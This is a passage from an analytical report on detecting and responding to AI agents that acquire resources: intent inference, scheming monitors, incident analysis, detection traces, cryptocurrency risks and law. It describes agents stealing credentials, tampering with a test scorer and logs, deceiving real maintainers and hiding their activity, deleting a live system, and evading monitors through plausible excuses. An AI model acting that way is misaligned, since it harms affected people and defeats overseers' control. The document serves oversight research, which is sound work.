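The trigger with 1,000 false alarms and 9 true ones has a p of 0.9%, which is enough to justify reading the log or pausing the agent for an hour, but not ending the run. The trigger with 10 false alarms and 9 true ones has a p of 47% and would justify all three. A much larger H would justify harsher responses to weak signals, which is a reason for stricter rules on an agent that works near a hospital's systems than on one that books meeting rooms.

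This calculation overstates the value of the milder responses because it assumes that each one prevents the whole loss, but an alert prevents nothing if nobody reads it in time. It also leaves out the effect of a thousand false alarms on reviewers, who may start closing alerts unread. For fast actions, a short automatic hold followed by human review can therefore be better than an alert alone, even though it interrupts more harmless runs.

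Ghifiardi's lab used a hold of this kind. The agent that used the decoy lost access for 15 minutes, while the others kept theirs. In a separate test on Google's cloud, the first refused request came within about 0.3 seconds of a login to a decoy server, and a legitimate program running at the same time completed all 100 of its requests. Ghifiardi recommends treating the use of a decoy as a strong but not conclusive signal, and favours responses that are narrow and easy to undo.

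In the failing test, the agent's request for a larger machine only needs an answer to the form. If the agent tries a decoy key, the system could suspend its access for 15 minutes and message the engineer. If it reaches the provider's sign-up page, the system should hold the sign-up until somebody approves the account. If the engineer refuses and the agent looks for yet another provider, the case for ending the run is much stronger.

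## How intent is inferred from behaviour

An agent that looks for another provider after the engineer has refused seems to have a goal besides passing the test. Reviewers constantly make judgements like this, often without defining what it means for software to want or intend something. Some researchers have proposed definitions based on what an agent would do in different circumstances, which a reviewer can apply without deciding whether the agent has a mind.

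### A test for intention

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, start from the idea that, roughly, an agent intended an outcome if it would have acted otherwise had its action made no difference to that outcome. Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, adapt this idea to AI systems by asking whether the agent would still prefer its original action if the outcome were going to happen whatever it did.

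In one example, Bob sets fire to his garage to collect the insurance, and the fire destroys Alice's car. If the insurer were going to pay him anyway, Bob would leave the garage alone, so he intended to get the money. If something else were going to destroy the car anyway, he would still light the fire. He therefore didn't intend to destroy the car, even though he knew it would burn.

In simplified form, the agent intended outcome O if:

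value(a) ≤ value(a′, with O as a would have left it)

Here a is the action the agent took, a′ is another action it could have taken, and the values are the agent's own expectations. If the condition holds, the agent has no reason to prefer a over a′ once O is secure.

In the failing-test example, suppose the agent values only a passing test, which is worth 10 to it, and the effort of opening the outside account subtracts 1. Opening the account then has a net value of 9. The table compares this with doing nothing.

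| Outcome that happens anyway | Value of doing nothing | Did the agent intend it? |
|---|---|---|
| The test passes | 10 | Yes |
| The agent gets a larger machine, which makes the test pass | 10 | Yes, as a means |
| The security team has an unknown machine to trace | 0 | No |

The second row shows that an agent can intend an acquisition without a sinister purpose. Ward and colleagues make the same point with the example of a robot that fetches coffee. The robot intends to get the beans, work the espresso machine and resist anyone who tries to switch it off, because it needs each step to deliver the coffee. Nearly every deliberate acquisition is intentional in this sense, so a reviewer needs to find out what else the agent intends to achieve by it.

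The simple test fails when an agent has two reasons to act and either would be enough. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner imagine that Louis plants a bomb to kill two people. If one of them were going to die anyway, he would still plant it to kill the other, so the simple test implies that he intended neither death. They therefore look for the smallest set of outcomes that would remove his reason to act if they were all going to happen anyway, and this set contains both deaths. Similarly, an agent might open an outside account both to pass the engineer's test and to have a machine that nobody can stop. If the engineer fixed that test, the agent would still open the account.

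The answer also depends on which alternative the reviewer compares the action with. In another of Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's examples, a man takes a job that pays $1,000 and impresses his girlfriend. He intends both results if the alternative is not working, but only to impress her if the alternative is another job with the same pay. Similarly, the failing-test agent intends to get a larger machine if the alternative to opening the account is doing nothing. If the alternative is sending the form again and getting a similar machine tomorrow, the agent intends only what the outside machine adds, which could be speed or freedom from the company's control.

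Reviewers can also disagree about what counts as a single outcome. A reviewer who treats "gets a machine" and "gets a machine the company can't switch off" as one outcome will conclude that the agent intended to escape control. A reviewer who separates them may conclude that it intended only to get a machine. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner accept that intention depends in this way on how the situation is modelled, and that people may disagree about which model is right.

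Ward and colleagues criticise part of the earlier definition because it lets an agent intend things it can't influence. They require the agent to believe that its action causes the outcome. An agent that finds an internet connection already open can therefore intend to use it, but can't have intended it to be open.

### Changing the situation to see what the agent does

Nobody can look up a trained model's values, so Ward and colleagues also give a purely behavioural version of the test. An observer guarantees the outcome in advance and checks whether the agent then acts differently. They prove that this test agrees with the definition based on the agent's beliefs and values, provided that the agent always adapts optimally and changes its behaviour only when it gains by doing so. They argue that GPT-4 came close enough to meeting these conditions for the test to be useful, but acknowledge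 that it is unclear how well the conditions fit language models.

The test works on CoinRun, a video game in which an agent has to collect a coin. Researchers trained one agent on levels where the coin was always at the far right. When they put the coin in front of it, the agent still ran to the end of the level, so getting the coin was not a sufficient reason for running there. A second agent, trained with the coin in many places, stopped heading for the end once it had the coin.

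Ward and colleagues tried the same thing with GPT-4 by editing its prompts. A user who feared a heart attack asked whether to chew some aspirin, and the model told the user to call an ambulance and not to self-treat. When the researchers added that an ambulance was already on its way, it recommended the aspirin. This suggests it gave the first answer to get the user to seek help.

The test worked less well in another trial, where GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4 but refused when the user added, "I already know how to make C-4." Taken literally, this result implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives. The added sentence was meant only to establish that the user already had this knowledge. Ward and colleagues suggest that it may also have helped GPT-4 recognise what the instructions were for or, if GPT-4 already knew, made it give more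 weight to avoiding harm.

An operator who replays an agent's run would have the same problem. In the failing-test example, the engineer could rerun the agent from just before it searched for a key, with the larger machine approved. If the agent runs the test and stops, it was probably looking for the key to get more memory. But the approval also shows the agent that somebody is reading its requests, and an agent with something to hide might stop for that reason. A better test would give the agent a machine that already has enough memory, so that it never has to ask.

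### Inferring a goal from a plan

Goal recognition is the problem of inferring an agent's goal from its actions. One approach, inverse planning, starts with a list of possible goals, works out how an agent with each goal would probably act, and compares these predictions with what the agent did.

Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum's *Action Understanding as Inverse Planning* (2009) tested whether people infer each other's goals this way. Participants watched animations of a figure moving around obstacles towards one of several marked points, and judged how likely each point was to be its goal. The researchers built a model on the assumption that the figure usually took efficient routes, and its estimates closely matched the participants' judgements. Ramírez and Geffner's *Probabilistic Plan Recognition Using Off-the-Shelf Classical Planners* (2010) then showed how ordinary planning software could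 do the calculation.

The following example uses invented numbers. Suppose that one agent in 1,000 wants lasting access to a company's systems, meaning access that will continue after its task ends. An agent that wants this requests a key with probability 0.9, while other agents do so with probability 0.2 because their tasks need one. After a request, the chance that the agent wants lasting access is:

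(0.001 × 0.9) / (0.001 × 0.9 + 0.999 × 0.2) ≈ 0.45%

The agent then stores a copy of the key outside the project. Suppose half of the agents seeking lasting access would do this at that point, but only one in 1,000 other agents would.

| What the agent does | Probability if it wants lasting access | Probability if it doesn't | Estimate afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | – | – | 0.1% |
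| Requests a key | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.45% |
| Stores a copy outside the project | 0.5 | 0.001 | 69% |

The request for a key barely changes the estimate because many harmless tasks need one. Making the copy changes it greatly because hardly any ordinary task needs a copy, even though half of the agents that want lasting access wouldn't make one. A reviewer should therefore look mainly for actions that the task doesn't explain. In the failing-test example, leaving the outside machine running after the test has passed would be stronger evidence of intent than opening the account, which helps with the test.

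The 69% estimate depends heavily on the figure of one in 1,000 for harmless agents that make copies. If 1% of harmless agents make copies, perhaps because they habitually back up settings files, the estimate falls to 18%. It also falls to 18% if only one agent in 10,000 wants lasting access. An operator can estimate the rate of harmless copying from ordinary runs, but will find it much harder to know how many agents want lasting access.

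Ramírez and Geffner's method derives such probabilities from the cost of plans. For a single step, the formula is:

P(step | goal) = 1 / (1 + e^(β × (c₁ − c₀)))

Here c₁ is the lowest cost of any plan for the goal that includes the step, and c₀ is the lowest cost of any plan for the goal that omits it. β reflects how reliably the agent avoids unnecessary cost.

Suppose copying the key adds one unnecessary action for an agent that only wants to pass the test, but saves four actions for one that wants lasting access. If β is 5, the copy is about 150 times as likely from the second agent, and the estimated probability that the agent wants lasting access rises from 0.45% to about 40%. If β is 1, the copy is less than four times as likely, and the estimate rises to only 1.6%. The same action is therefore much stronger evidence of intent when the agent is careful than when it is careless. Gemini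 2.5 Pro, which invented jobs for itself in the SysAdmin experiment, is probably a careless agent in this sense.

### Why behaviour alone can't settle the goal

To use this formula, an operator has to assume how competent the agent is at pursuing its goals. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) show in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that no amount of observation can replace this assumption.

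They describe an agent by a reward function R, which represents what it wants, and a planner p, which turns those wants into behaviour. The observer sees only the resulting policy π, a complete rule for what the agent does in every situation:

p(R) = π

For any policy and any reward function, some planner maps the reward function to the policy. An agent that opens an outside account may want the account and be good at getting what it wants. It may instead want to avoid such accounts but always choose the worst action for its own goals. Or it may want nothing and simply behave this way. All three descriptions predict the same actions.

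Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring the simplest explanation doesn't rule out the last two, absurd as they sound. They measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that would produce it. Once a program contains the agent's policy, it needs only a few more instructions to add that the agent wants whatever it does, or that it wants nothing. A realistic explanation of the agent's aims and its particular mistakes needs more. Reversing both the goal and the planner also turns a sensible explanation into its opposite, and adds almost nothing to the program's length. Part of this argument is informal, since program length depends on the programming language.

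The paper's argument about machines inferring human preferences applies equally to people inferring a machine's goals. Goal recognition can still be useful. People constantly infer each other's goals and often agree, which Armstrong and Mindermann take as a sign that they share assumptions about rationality. An operator can reasonably assume that an agent that has just finished a difficult piece of software isn't systematically choosing the worst action for its own goals, but should treat this as an assumption, and a weaker one when the agent is confused or stuck.

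The result also matters less to someone who only wants to predict the agent, because Armstrong and Mindermann's observer already knows what the agent would do in every situation. Even with that knowledge, the observer can't tell what the agent's goals are. But operators see only a few runs and have to guess how the agent would act elsewhere, so they need some idea of its goals.

### Monitors that see only actions

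*Constitutional Black-Box Monitoring for Scheming in LLM Agents* tests how well language models can detect scheming from the user's messages, the agent's tool calls and their results. Scheming here means that an agent deceives people about its actions and intentions while pursuing a misaligned goal.

The researchers had too few real examples, so they used AI models to write 2,000 transcripts, half with scheming and half without. They used the transcripts to choose the monitors' instructions, then tested the monitors on 7,500 runs in which agents used real software in closed environments. The runs covered five settings and three agent models, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In half of the runs, the researchers gave the agent a harmful side task, such as adding a hidden administrator account or forwarding confidential emails. They removed this instruction from the transcript before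 the monitor saw it. The monitor gave each run a suspicion score from 1 to 10.

They scored each monitor by the average share of scheming runs it caught at false-alarm rates between 0 and 20%. A perfect monitor would score 1, and random guessing would score 0.1. The best monitors from the two sets of synthetic transcripts scored 0.853 and 0.866. More elaborate tuning rarely helped, and a monitor tuned on 1,000 runs from the test environments scored only 0.81.

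These are good results for monitors that never saw the agents' reasoning, but the task was easier in some ways than an operator's. An operator with very few bad runs needs a false-alarm rate far below 1%, and an average over rates up to 20% doesn't show how a monitor would perform at that level. The researchers also excluded about half of the runs with a side task because the agent didn't complete it, but an operator would want to catch failed attempts too.

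The researchers chose egregious side tasks, and the harmless runs had no side task. So the scores mainly show that monitors can distinguish sabotage from ordinary work. In the failing-test case, a monitor would have to distinguish an overeager agent from one that wants a hidden machine, which the study suggests is harder. Common mistakes the researchers found in the monitors' explanations included accepting a plausible technical excuse and mistaking scheming for excessive helpfulness. Some agents also got past the monitor by openly mentioning a suspicious action and describing it as harmless.

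### What the agents wanted from Hugging Face

People have disagreed about the motive for the July intrusion despite having thousands of recorded actions to study. According to The Decoder, OpenAI reported that its agents broke in to steal solutions to a cybersecurity test. Fortune (2026), discussing Hugging Face's technical report, also wrote that the models were looking for answers in the company's datasets. But Adrien Carreira, who helped write that report, said the agent "wasn't trying to break things" but was mapping out what it could do.

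METR (2026) concluded instead that the attack grew out of the agents' joint projects to fool or tamper with ExploitGym's automated scorer, and that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the scorer worked. Summarizing the same investigation for Redwood Research, Greenblatt reports that the agents had a universal cheat for the test within four hours, then spent days trying to get the scorer to accept cheats, including by tampering with logs.

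This sequence is close to a natural version of Ward and colleagues' test. If the agents had wanted only a way to produce the answers, they should have stopped once they had one. They continued, so they probably wanted something else, and METR's explanation fits. But the test isn't conclusive. Genuine solutions could have been useful to agents that expected the scorer to check how they had solved a task. Hundreds of agents took part, and they may not all have had the same reason.

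Some of the disagreement may be about emphasis, since in both explanations the agents were trying to do well on the test. Dubach notes that a later edit to one of the public accounts replaced stronger language about answer keys with a statement about apparent connections. In its August summary, OpenAI says more generally that the models' actions were "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks".

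The agents' motive would not have mattered to a tripwire on 10 July, when they obtained other people's credentials, because neither motive would have justified using them. The motive matters more for preventing a repeat. If the agents wanted solutions, OpenAI could keep solutions out of their reach, but if they wanted to get past the scorer, it would be more useful to remove the impossible tasks and change what the scorer rewards. METR has since urged AI companies to log such incidents and have the most serious ones investigated, including what "motives" lay behind them and how training produced those motives.

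### Whether the agent knew the people were real

The dispute about AISI's worst run is over what the agent believed. AISI says it can't yet be certain when the agent understood it was acting in the real world, or how far it thought it was in a fictional test. Its analysis so far gives "a mixed picture".

Both formal definitions of intent take the agent's beliefs into account. They share an example in which Louis, on his way to murder his uncle, accidentally runs over a pedestrian who turns out to be the uncle. Louis wanted his uncle dead but didn't intend to kill him in this way, because he didn't know who the pedestrian was. Similarly, if AISI's agent believed that the project's maintainers were characters in an exercise, it intended to deceive characters, not the real people it contacted.

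When somebody challenged its code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered continuing under a new identity. This could suggest that it knew it was not in a simulation, but an agent playing an attacker in a simulation would also have reason to hide from simulated defenders. If the agent was about as likely to hide its activity under either belief, the concealment is very weak evidence of which one it held.

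Better evidence would come from an action that makes sense under only one of the two beliefs, or from reruns that change what the agent knows. When Anthropic reran the Python package incident this way, stronger evidence that the internet was real changed what Mythos 5 wrote much more than how it acted. The same model produced AISI's worst run, but that was a different task, so the result may not carry over.

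AISI didn't need to settle any of this before ending the runs, because the maintainers were real whatever the agent believed. An agent that repeatedly mistakes real people for fictional ones is also dangerous.

### How criminal law treats preparation

Courts have long had to decide how far a person may go towards a crime before the state can punish them. The Model Penal Code, which the American Law Institute published in 1962 and many states have drawn on, defines an attempt as a "substantial step" towards a crime by someone who means to commit it. The step must strongly corroborate the person's criminal purpose. The code's examples include scouting the place of the planned crime and possessing materials that have no lawful use for that person in the circumstances. As in the example of the copied key, the best evidence is an act that an innocent purpose doesn't explain.

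English law treats conduct as an attempt at a later stage than the Model Penal Code does. Under the Criminal Attempts Act 1981, a person is guilty of an attempt only if they intend the offence and do something "more than merely preparatory" to committing it. In *R v Geddes* (1996), a man entered a school where he had no right to be and left behind a rucksack containing a large knife, rope and masking tape. A jury convicted him of attempted false imprisonment. The Court of Appeal did not doubt his intention, but it quashed the conviction because he had never approached or spoken to a pupil, and so had prepared for the crime without beginning to commit it. An American court that followed the Model Penal Code could well have upheld the conviction.

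Legislators have filled part of this gap with possession offences, which work more like a tripwire on acquisition. In England it is an offence to carry most knives in public without a good reason, and the prosecution doesn't have to prove any plan to hurt someone. A chef taking knives home from work has a good reason but has to show it. The Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes it an offence to access a computer knowing that the access is unauthorised, whatever the purpose. A separate offence with a higher maximum sentence applies if the person also intends a further crime.

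An operator could copy this arrangement with a rule against holding an unapproved key. The rule would apply regardless of the agent's purpose, and evidence of a further plan would lead to a harsher response. The agent would have to justify holding the key, but its own explanation shouldn't be enough, so the reviewer could check whether the task needed one.

### Proof for a pause

Possession offences are controversial because people who would never have hurt anyone can be convicted of them. The case for requiring proof of intent depends largely on what a wrong decision does to the accused, so this serious objection to imprisoning a person is only a weak objection to pausing an AI agent for an hour.

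US police can briefly stop someone on reasonable suspicion, which requires far less evidence than a conviction. In *Terry v. Ohio* (1968), a Cleveland detective watched two men take turns walking past a shop and looking through its window, about a dozen times in all. He suspected that they were planning a robbery, so he stopped them, patted them down and found guns. The US Supreme Court upheld the search, reasoning that each act was "perhaps innocent in itself" but that together they warranted further investigation.

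The copied-key example shows the same difference. With the costs from the earlier threshold example, pausing the run is worthwhile when the estimated probability is above about 0.2%, and ending it is worthwhile above about 3.8%. The estimate of 69% after the copy easily justifies both, though hardly anyone would call it proof beyond reasonable doubt. By these thresholds, even the 0.45% estimate after the key request would justify a pause. But pausing at that point would interrupt a fifth of all harmless runs, which few companies would tolerate for long, so a note in the log seems more realistic.

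Stronger responses, such as retraining a model or withdrawing it from customers, need better evidence of motive than a pause does, because a mistake could be expensive and leave the real cause in place. A pause gives the developer time to look for that evidence. In the failing-test example, the engineer could hold the account registration and rerun a copy of the agent on a machine with enough memory. If the copy passes the test and stops, lack of memory probably explains the search for a key. If it still tries to open an outside account, the engineer should keep the original agent paused and find out what the account is for.

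## Who can see an acquisition and who must act on it

A tripwire needs people who can see an acquisition, recognise it and stop what comes next, but they often work for different organisations. The engineer in the failing-test example can hold the agent's registration with another provider only if it passes through software that the company controls. If the agent is already working from a machine elsewhere, the company may first hear of the account when an invoice arrives. The other provider sees the registration immediately, but to that provider the agent looks like any other new customer.

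| Resource | Who is likely to see it first | What they may not know | What they can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | The cloud provider | That the customer is an agent, or what its task is | Refuse or switch off the machine |
| Credentials | The company running the agent, or the key's owner once somebody uses it | The company may not know whose key it is, and the owner may not know who is using it | The company can stop the agent, and the owner can cancel the key |
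| Money | The bank or payment service | Whether the task needed the purchase | Refuse, delay or sometimes reverse the payment |
| Accounts and identities | The site where the agent registers | That the applicant isn't a person | Close the account |
| Network access | The company running the agent | Why the agent connected | Block the connection |
| Human help | The person the agent approaches | That an agent is asking | Refuse |

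The company running the agent is usually in the best position to see an acquisition and act on it, because it knows the task, can read the tool calls and can end the run. It sees much less once the agent is working on somebody else's systems. The owner of a stolen key can revoke it for every agent that has a copy, but has to notice the theft first. Hugging Face noticed the July intrusion but couldn't tell whose agents were responsible.

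How much the developer sees depends on where the model and its tools run. Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026), in *Signals in the Noise*, distinguish four arrangements:

- A company runs the agent in its own cloud environment and calls the developer's model. The developer can log those calls, and the company can log the tools. Some developers let business customers turn off the logging of inputs and outputs.
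- A software vendor builds the agent into a product. Each client sees a filtered record of its own activity, and only the vendor can see a pattern across hundreds of clients.
- The tools run on the user's machine while the reasoning happens on the developer's servers, as with Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code. Records of what happened on the machine stay with the user.
- Somebody runs a downloadable model on their own hardware, and no developer, vendor or cloud provider sees anything.

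An acquisition can also look authorised to everyone. Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) warns that highly advanced systems might manipulate poorly informed users into giving them more permissions. The logs would then show only that a user had approved the request.

### Fourteen interviews and two threat models

Bollinger and colleagues mainly wanted to know what someone outside all these organisations could detect. They asked whether methods for tracking human adversaries through public information would also work on AI systems. Over twelve weeks, they reviewed the literature and interviewed 14 unnamed specialists in fields such as AI security, weapons non-proliferation and human rights investigations.

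They describe two ways people might lose control. In the first, a power-seeking agent escapes its developer and gathers resources. In their invented example, an agent inside an AI company submits normal-looking requests for more compute and uses stolen credentials to copy itself to outside servers. It then pays for more compute with cryptocurrency it earned by reporting software flaws for rewards.

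In the second case, an institution gives an agent broad access, and the agent pursues its assigned targets in ways nobody intended. A defence ministry's logistics agent might reroute supplies to improve its efficiency figures and justify each decision well enough that nobody looks further.

An acquisition tripwire suits the first case much better than the second, where the agent already has everything it needs. Bollinger and colleagues consider the second case nearer-term and want early efforts to focus on it. They cite a December 2025 incident in which a coding agent at AWS was assigned a routine bug fix. The agent instead used access it already had to delete and rebuild the live system, causing a 13-hour outage.

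But the paper also calls for monitors to detect when an authorised agent starts obtaining outside compute, money or network access, and an acquisition rule could do that.

### Twelve traces

The study rates 12 traces that an AI system operating outside human control might leave, scoring each for feasibility and value. Feasibility is how reliably an analyst could detect the trace with current public methods, allowing for agents that hide it. Value is how much the analyst would learn from it.

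| Trace | Feasibility | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Transcripts from users that show manipulative or disobedient behaviour | High | High |
| Work far more thorough or sophisticated than the task needs | High | High |
| Traffic to the providers that run frontier models | Medium | High |
| Plausible explanations that hide what a system is doing | Medium | High |
| Unexpected external connections, or copies on other machines | Low, but high with regulatory access | High |
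| Procurement records, budgets and filings that show an institution drifting | High | Medium |
| Activity in public code repositories, including leaked keys | High | Medium |
| Reports in AI incident databases | High | Medium |
| Security records of software vendors and their suppliers | Medium | Medium |
| Habits in setting up infrastructure, such as favourite domain names | Medium | Medium |
| Odd chains of decisions, such as replaying training data | Medium | Medium |
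| Continuous activity at a non-human pace | Medium | Low |

Only a few of these are close to acquisitions, mainly the external connections and the leaked keys. None specifically covers an agent's payments, which the authors list as a priority for further research. They call the ratings working assessments and had no confirmed case to test them on. The study was published on 23 June 2026, 18 days before agents obtained Hugging Face's production secrets.

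### Traffic to the model providers

An agent that relies on a frontier model hosted elsewhere must send the provider a request for each step of its reasoning. One interviewee, a cybersecurity director, said running such a model takes at least 8 to 16 specialised processors, and 72 or more for some designs. Few providers can supply this, and their internet addresses are known. The requests are encrypted, but whoever runs the agent's network can still see which addresses a machine contacts and when. The agent can change its accounts or slow its pace, but it can't reason without the connection. The director called watching this traffic "the single most reliable detection strategy available today".

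The authors repeat this as a general finding, although the quotation comes from one person. They rate feasibility as only medium because ordinary developers send the same kind of traffic all day, so a connection stands out only if its scale or timing is unusual. An agent's bill may not stand out either, since the authors estimate that a very active agent might write 5 million tokens a day, at a cost of about $75.

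They also seem wrong that outsiders could watch this traffic without privileged access, since elsewhere in the study they list it among the traces that are invisible without access to the agent's machine. The method would have added little in July, because the agents were OpenAI's own and it already had the logs. An agent could also avoid the model providers by running a downloadable model on rented processors, in which case the cloud provider would be the one to watch.

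Outsiders have a harder time finding unexpected external connections. They can search public logs of website security certificates or databases of past address look-ups. These may reveal an agent that sets up a new site, but probably not one that logs in to an existing machine with a stolen key. Private companies hold better evidence in their cloud logs, billing records and network data, so the rating rises from low to high if a regulator can obtain it.

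One interviewee thought companies were "deeply unlikely" to share such data voluntarily and saw regulation as the only realistic solution. The study nevertheless advises policymakers to pursue voluntary sharing, on the grounds that mandatory disclosure is probably not politically possible at present. It recommends copying the arrangements through which financial firms exchange signs of fraud without revealing proprietary data. Those arrangements took years to build, so outsiders are unlikely to get the data soon.

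### What the experts doubted

A software engineer told the team that it would be futile to try to distinguish agents from people by their technical traces, because both increasingly use the same devices, browsers and accounts. The engineer recommended monitoring agents as if they were human intruders. The difficulty of telling agents from people matters less for an acquisition tripwire, since a rule against using a stolen key can apply to anyone.

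All three experts who discussed behaviour distrusted timing as a main signal, because an agent can limit its activity to office hours. They had more confidence in signs of excess. For example, an agent might disguise an entire codebase, where a human attacker might disguise only one function.

Another interviewee, who had worked on security detection, described years of attempts to flag unusual server and browser behaviour automatically and said "we never really succeeded at that". Human-written descriptions of known attacks had worked better. An AI safety researcher still considered anomaly detection the best approach to threats nobody has seen before. For many acquisitions, there is no need to choose between these methods, because a rule against opening outside accounts works even if nobody can foresee what an agent would do with one.

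Some of the doubts were about staff, who check agents less carefully as the agents prove useful and lose track of what they have done. One interviewee expected cases in which agents simply did things and "humans allowed them to do that because they got lazy". The first person to see an acquisition may then approve it without reading the request.

### Reports from users

The first trace in the table comes from the Loss of Control Observatory, a project of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a UK think tank. It collects chatbot conversations and command logs that people have posted on X and looks for signs of scheming. According to Eastern Eye, a British newspaper, the Observatory counts a case only if there is clear evidence suggesting scheming or related behaviour. Among more than 183,000 transcripts from October 2025 to March 2026, it found 698 incidents, with 4.9 times as many in the last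 month as in the first. In one, an agent published a hostile article about a software developer who had rejected its code.

The OECD's *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026) is an AI-generated summary in the organisation's incident monitor. It puts the July 2026 count at over 300, nearly double June's, and says that AISI funds the Observatory.

Growing interest in the subject probably explains only part of the earlier rise. Posts discussing scheming rose only 1.7-fold over the same period, according to the Observatory's own comparison, which is quoted in a commentary from the technology company Sify that rejects the idea that AI systems scheme at all. But more people may have been using agents, so the figures don't show that each agent misbehaved more often. The July increase is even harder to interpret, because that month's widely reported incidents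 may have made users more likely to notice and post about such behaviour.

Like other collections of public reports, the Observatory can't provide a base rate for a tripwire. It is also slow, because a user has to notice what happened and decide to publish it. It could still help operators write rules by showing what agents try to obtain in everyday use.

### An agent with a wallet

When an agent pays by card, a bank knows whose card it is and can refuse the payment. *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors* (Marino and Juels, 2026) argues that cryptocurrency removes much of this control. A cryptocurrency wallet manages pairs of cryptographic keys, each with a public key that provides an address for receiving money and a private key that lets anyone who holds it spend that money. An agent can create as many addresses as it likes without proving who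 it is.

The agent creates the keys by running a calculation on its own machine, so only someone who can monitor that machine has a chance of seeing it happen. Outsiders may see nothing until money arrives. After that, on most systems, anyone can see the amount of each transfer and the addresses involved, because the ledger, called a blockchain, is public. They can't see who owns an address or whether the owner is a person or an agent, whereas a bank's records have a name attached but are private.

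An agent can also use a smart contract, a program on the blockchain that holds money and pays it out automatically when set conditions are met. Compute suppliers could sell to an agent this way without knowing or trusting the buyer. In one of Marino and Juels's examples, a user tells an agent to increase its cryptocurrency holdings, and the agent launches a pyramid scheme as a smart contract. The contract could keep taking victims' money after the operator has shut the agent down, so a tripwire that only ends the run after the launch would not stop the scheme.

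Some companies can still intervene when an agent uses cryptocurrency. Exchanges, where people swap cryptocurrency for ordinary money, often have to identify their customers. Companies that hold the keys to their customers' wallets can refuse a transfer. The issuers of major stablecoins, which are cryptocurrencies tied to the value of a currency such as the dollar, can freeze funds. But an agent could choose an exchange with lax checks, pass its money through a service that obscures where it came from, or pay a supplier directly in stablecoins.

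Marino and Juels want developers to test agents for harmful use of cryptocurrency before giving them access to it, and to test all agents for the ability to get access on their own. They also call for research into several safeguards:

- limits on funding and spending
- wallets that need more than one signature to make a payment, possibly including one from another trusted AI agent
- kill switches for smart contracts that agents create
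- tools that help exchanges and wallet companies recognise agents' transactions
- proof of human approval, such as a fingerprint or face scan, before a stablecoin issuer allows an unusual payment

Requiring a second signature to approve payments would work well for a wallet that the operator sets up, but an agent that secretly creates its own wallet can leave the requirement out. The operator would also need a rule against creating wallets, enforced on the agent's machine. The human approval check could cover both kinds of wallet if the agent uses a stablecoin that supports it, although Marino and Juels warn that an agent might deceive the person into approving the payment.

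A blockchain's public ledger sometimes lets investigators identify an owner, and some smart contracts have a way to undo harm. But one expert in Bollinger's study said that analysts may overestimate how much a blockchain reveals about a particular agent.

### What the law requires

Identity checks for cloud customers come closest to a legal duty triggered by an acquisition. In January 2024, the US Department of Commerce proposed that American cloud providers verify the identity of foreign customers and report those who train large AI models that could be used in malicious cyber activity. If the failing-test agent opened its account in the name of someone abroad, the provider would have to verify the customer's identity whatever the machine was for, but wouldn't have to report the customer, because running a software test isn't training a model.

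The proposal doesn't seem to have become a final rule by late 2026. President Trump revoked the 2023 executive order behind the reporting duty in January 2025, though the identity checks also rested on a 2021 order. Even under a final rule, an agent using a real customer's stolen account could avoid a new identity check.

California's SB 53, in effect since January 2026, requires developers of frontier models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert an authority within 24 hours. These incidents include loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury. They also include a model's use of deception to get around its developer's controls or monitoring, if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe and didn't happen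 in a test designed to elicit it.

An acquisition alone would therefore not trigger the duty to report. The deception clause could cover an agent that disguised a credential to get past a scanner, but only if the incident also showed the greater risk of catastrophe.

The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, explains how developers of the most capable models can meet their duties under the EU AI Act, including reporting serious incidents. Signatories have five days to make an initial report of a serious cybersecurity breach, which can include a model copying out its own weights, and two days to report serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. Breaking into another company to steal a key might qualify as a serious breach, but opening an unauthorised account almost certainly wouldn't. The Act's duties have applied since August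 2025, and under its timetable the European Commission could enforce them from August 2026.

Apollo Research notes that both texts refer to loss of control, but argues that policymakers need not read those references as covering every minor deviation. Most unauthorised acquisitions would be minor in this sense until they led to serious damage.

At a meeting of the International Dialogues on AI Safety in Beijing in March 2024, Chinese and Western scientists, including Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, proposed a broader red line on power seeking: "No AI system should take actions to unduly increase its power and influence." An acquisition alone could cross that line, but only if somebody judges it undue. The statement had no legal force and gave nobody a duty to check or respond.

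### Privacy, secrecy and unanswered alarms

Nearly all the traffic to model providers comes from ordinary users and businesses. Monitoring it would show who uses AI and when, even if nobody could read the messages. Identity checks would also affect people with good reasons to rent a server anonymously, such as a journalist protecting a source.

Bollinger and colleagues suggest starting with anonymised totals and exploring whether the UK's existing rules on keeping internet records allow this. Totals would protect users better, but they can't show which machine an agent is using, so investigators would need narrower access, perhaps with a court's permission, to follow up an alarm. An operator that monitors only its own agents avoids much of this problem.

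Companies also have reasons for secrecy. Logs can reveal a client's business or a weakness in its defences, and a vendor has no general obligation to tell one client about a pattern it sees among others. Sharing only the signs of an incident, such as a stolen key's identifier or the address an agent used, would expose less. Publishing detection methods in detail could also help agents evade them, so Bollinger and colleagues would share the most specific methods only with practitioners.

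Sharing an alert doesn't guarantee that anyone will act on it. People can file reports with several AI incident databases, but Bollinger and colleagues found no mechanism that commits a government or company to investigate those reports. They propose an international monitoring body with about $50 million for its first two or three years, mainly from philanthropists. It could not compel anyone to provide data, and it would leave the response to others. A legal duty to investigate every alert would go too far, given how many would be false.

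A company can at least make the first response automatic. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) recommends automatic circuit breakers for accidental losses of control, designed to reset quickly like the rules that halt trading on a stock exchange. For an AI that is deliberately working against people, it recommends planned steps that authorised officials escalate and keep in place until they have verified that the threat is gone.

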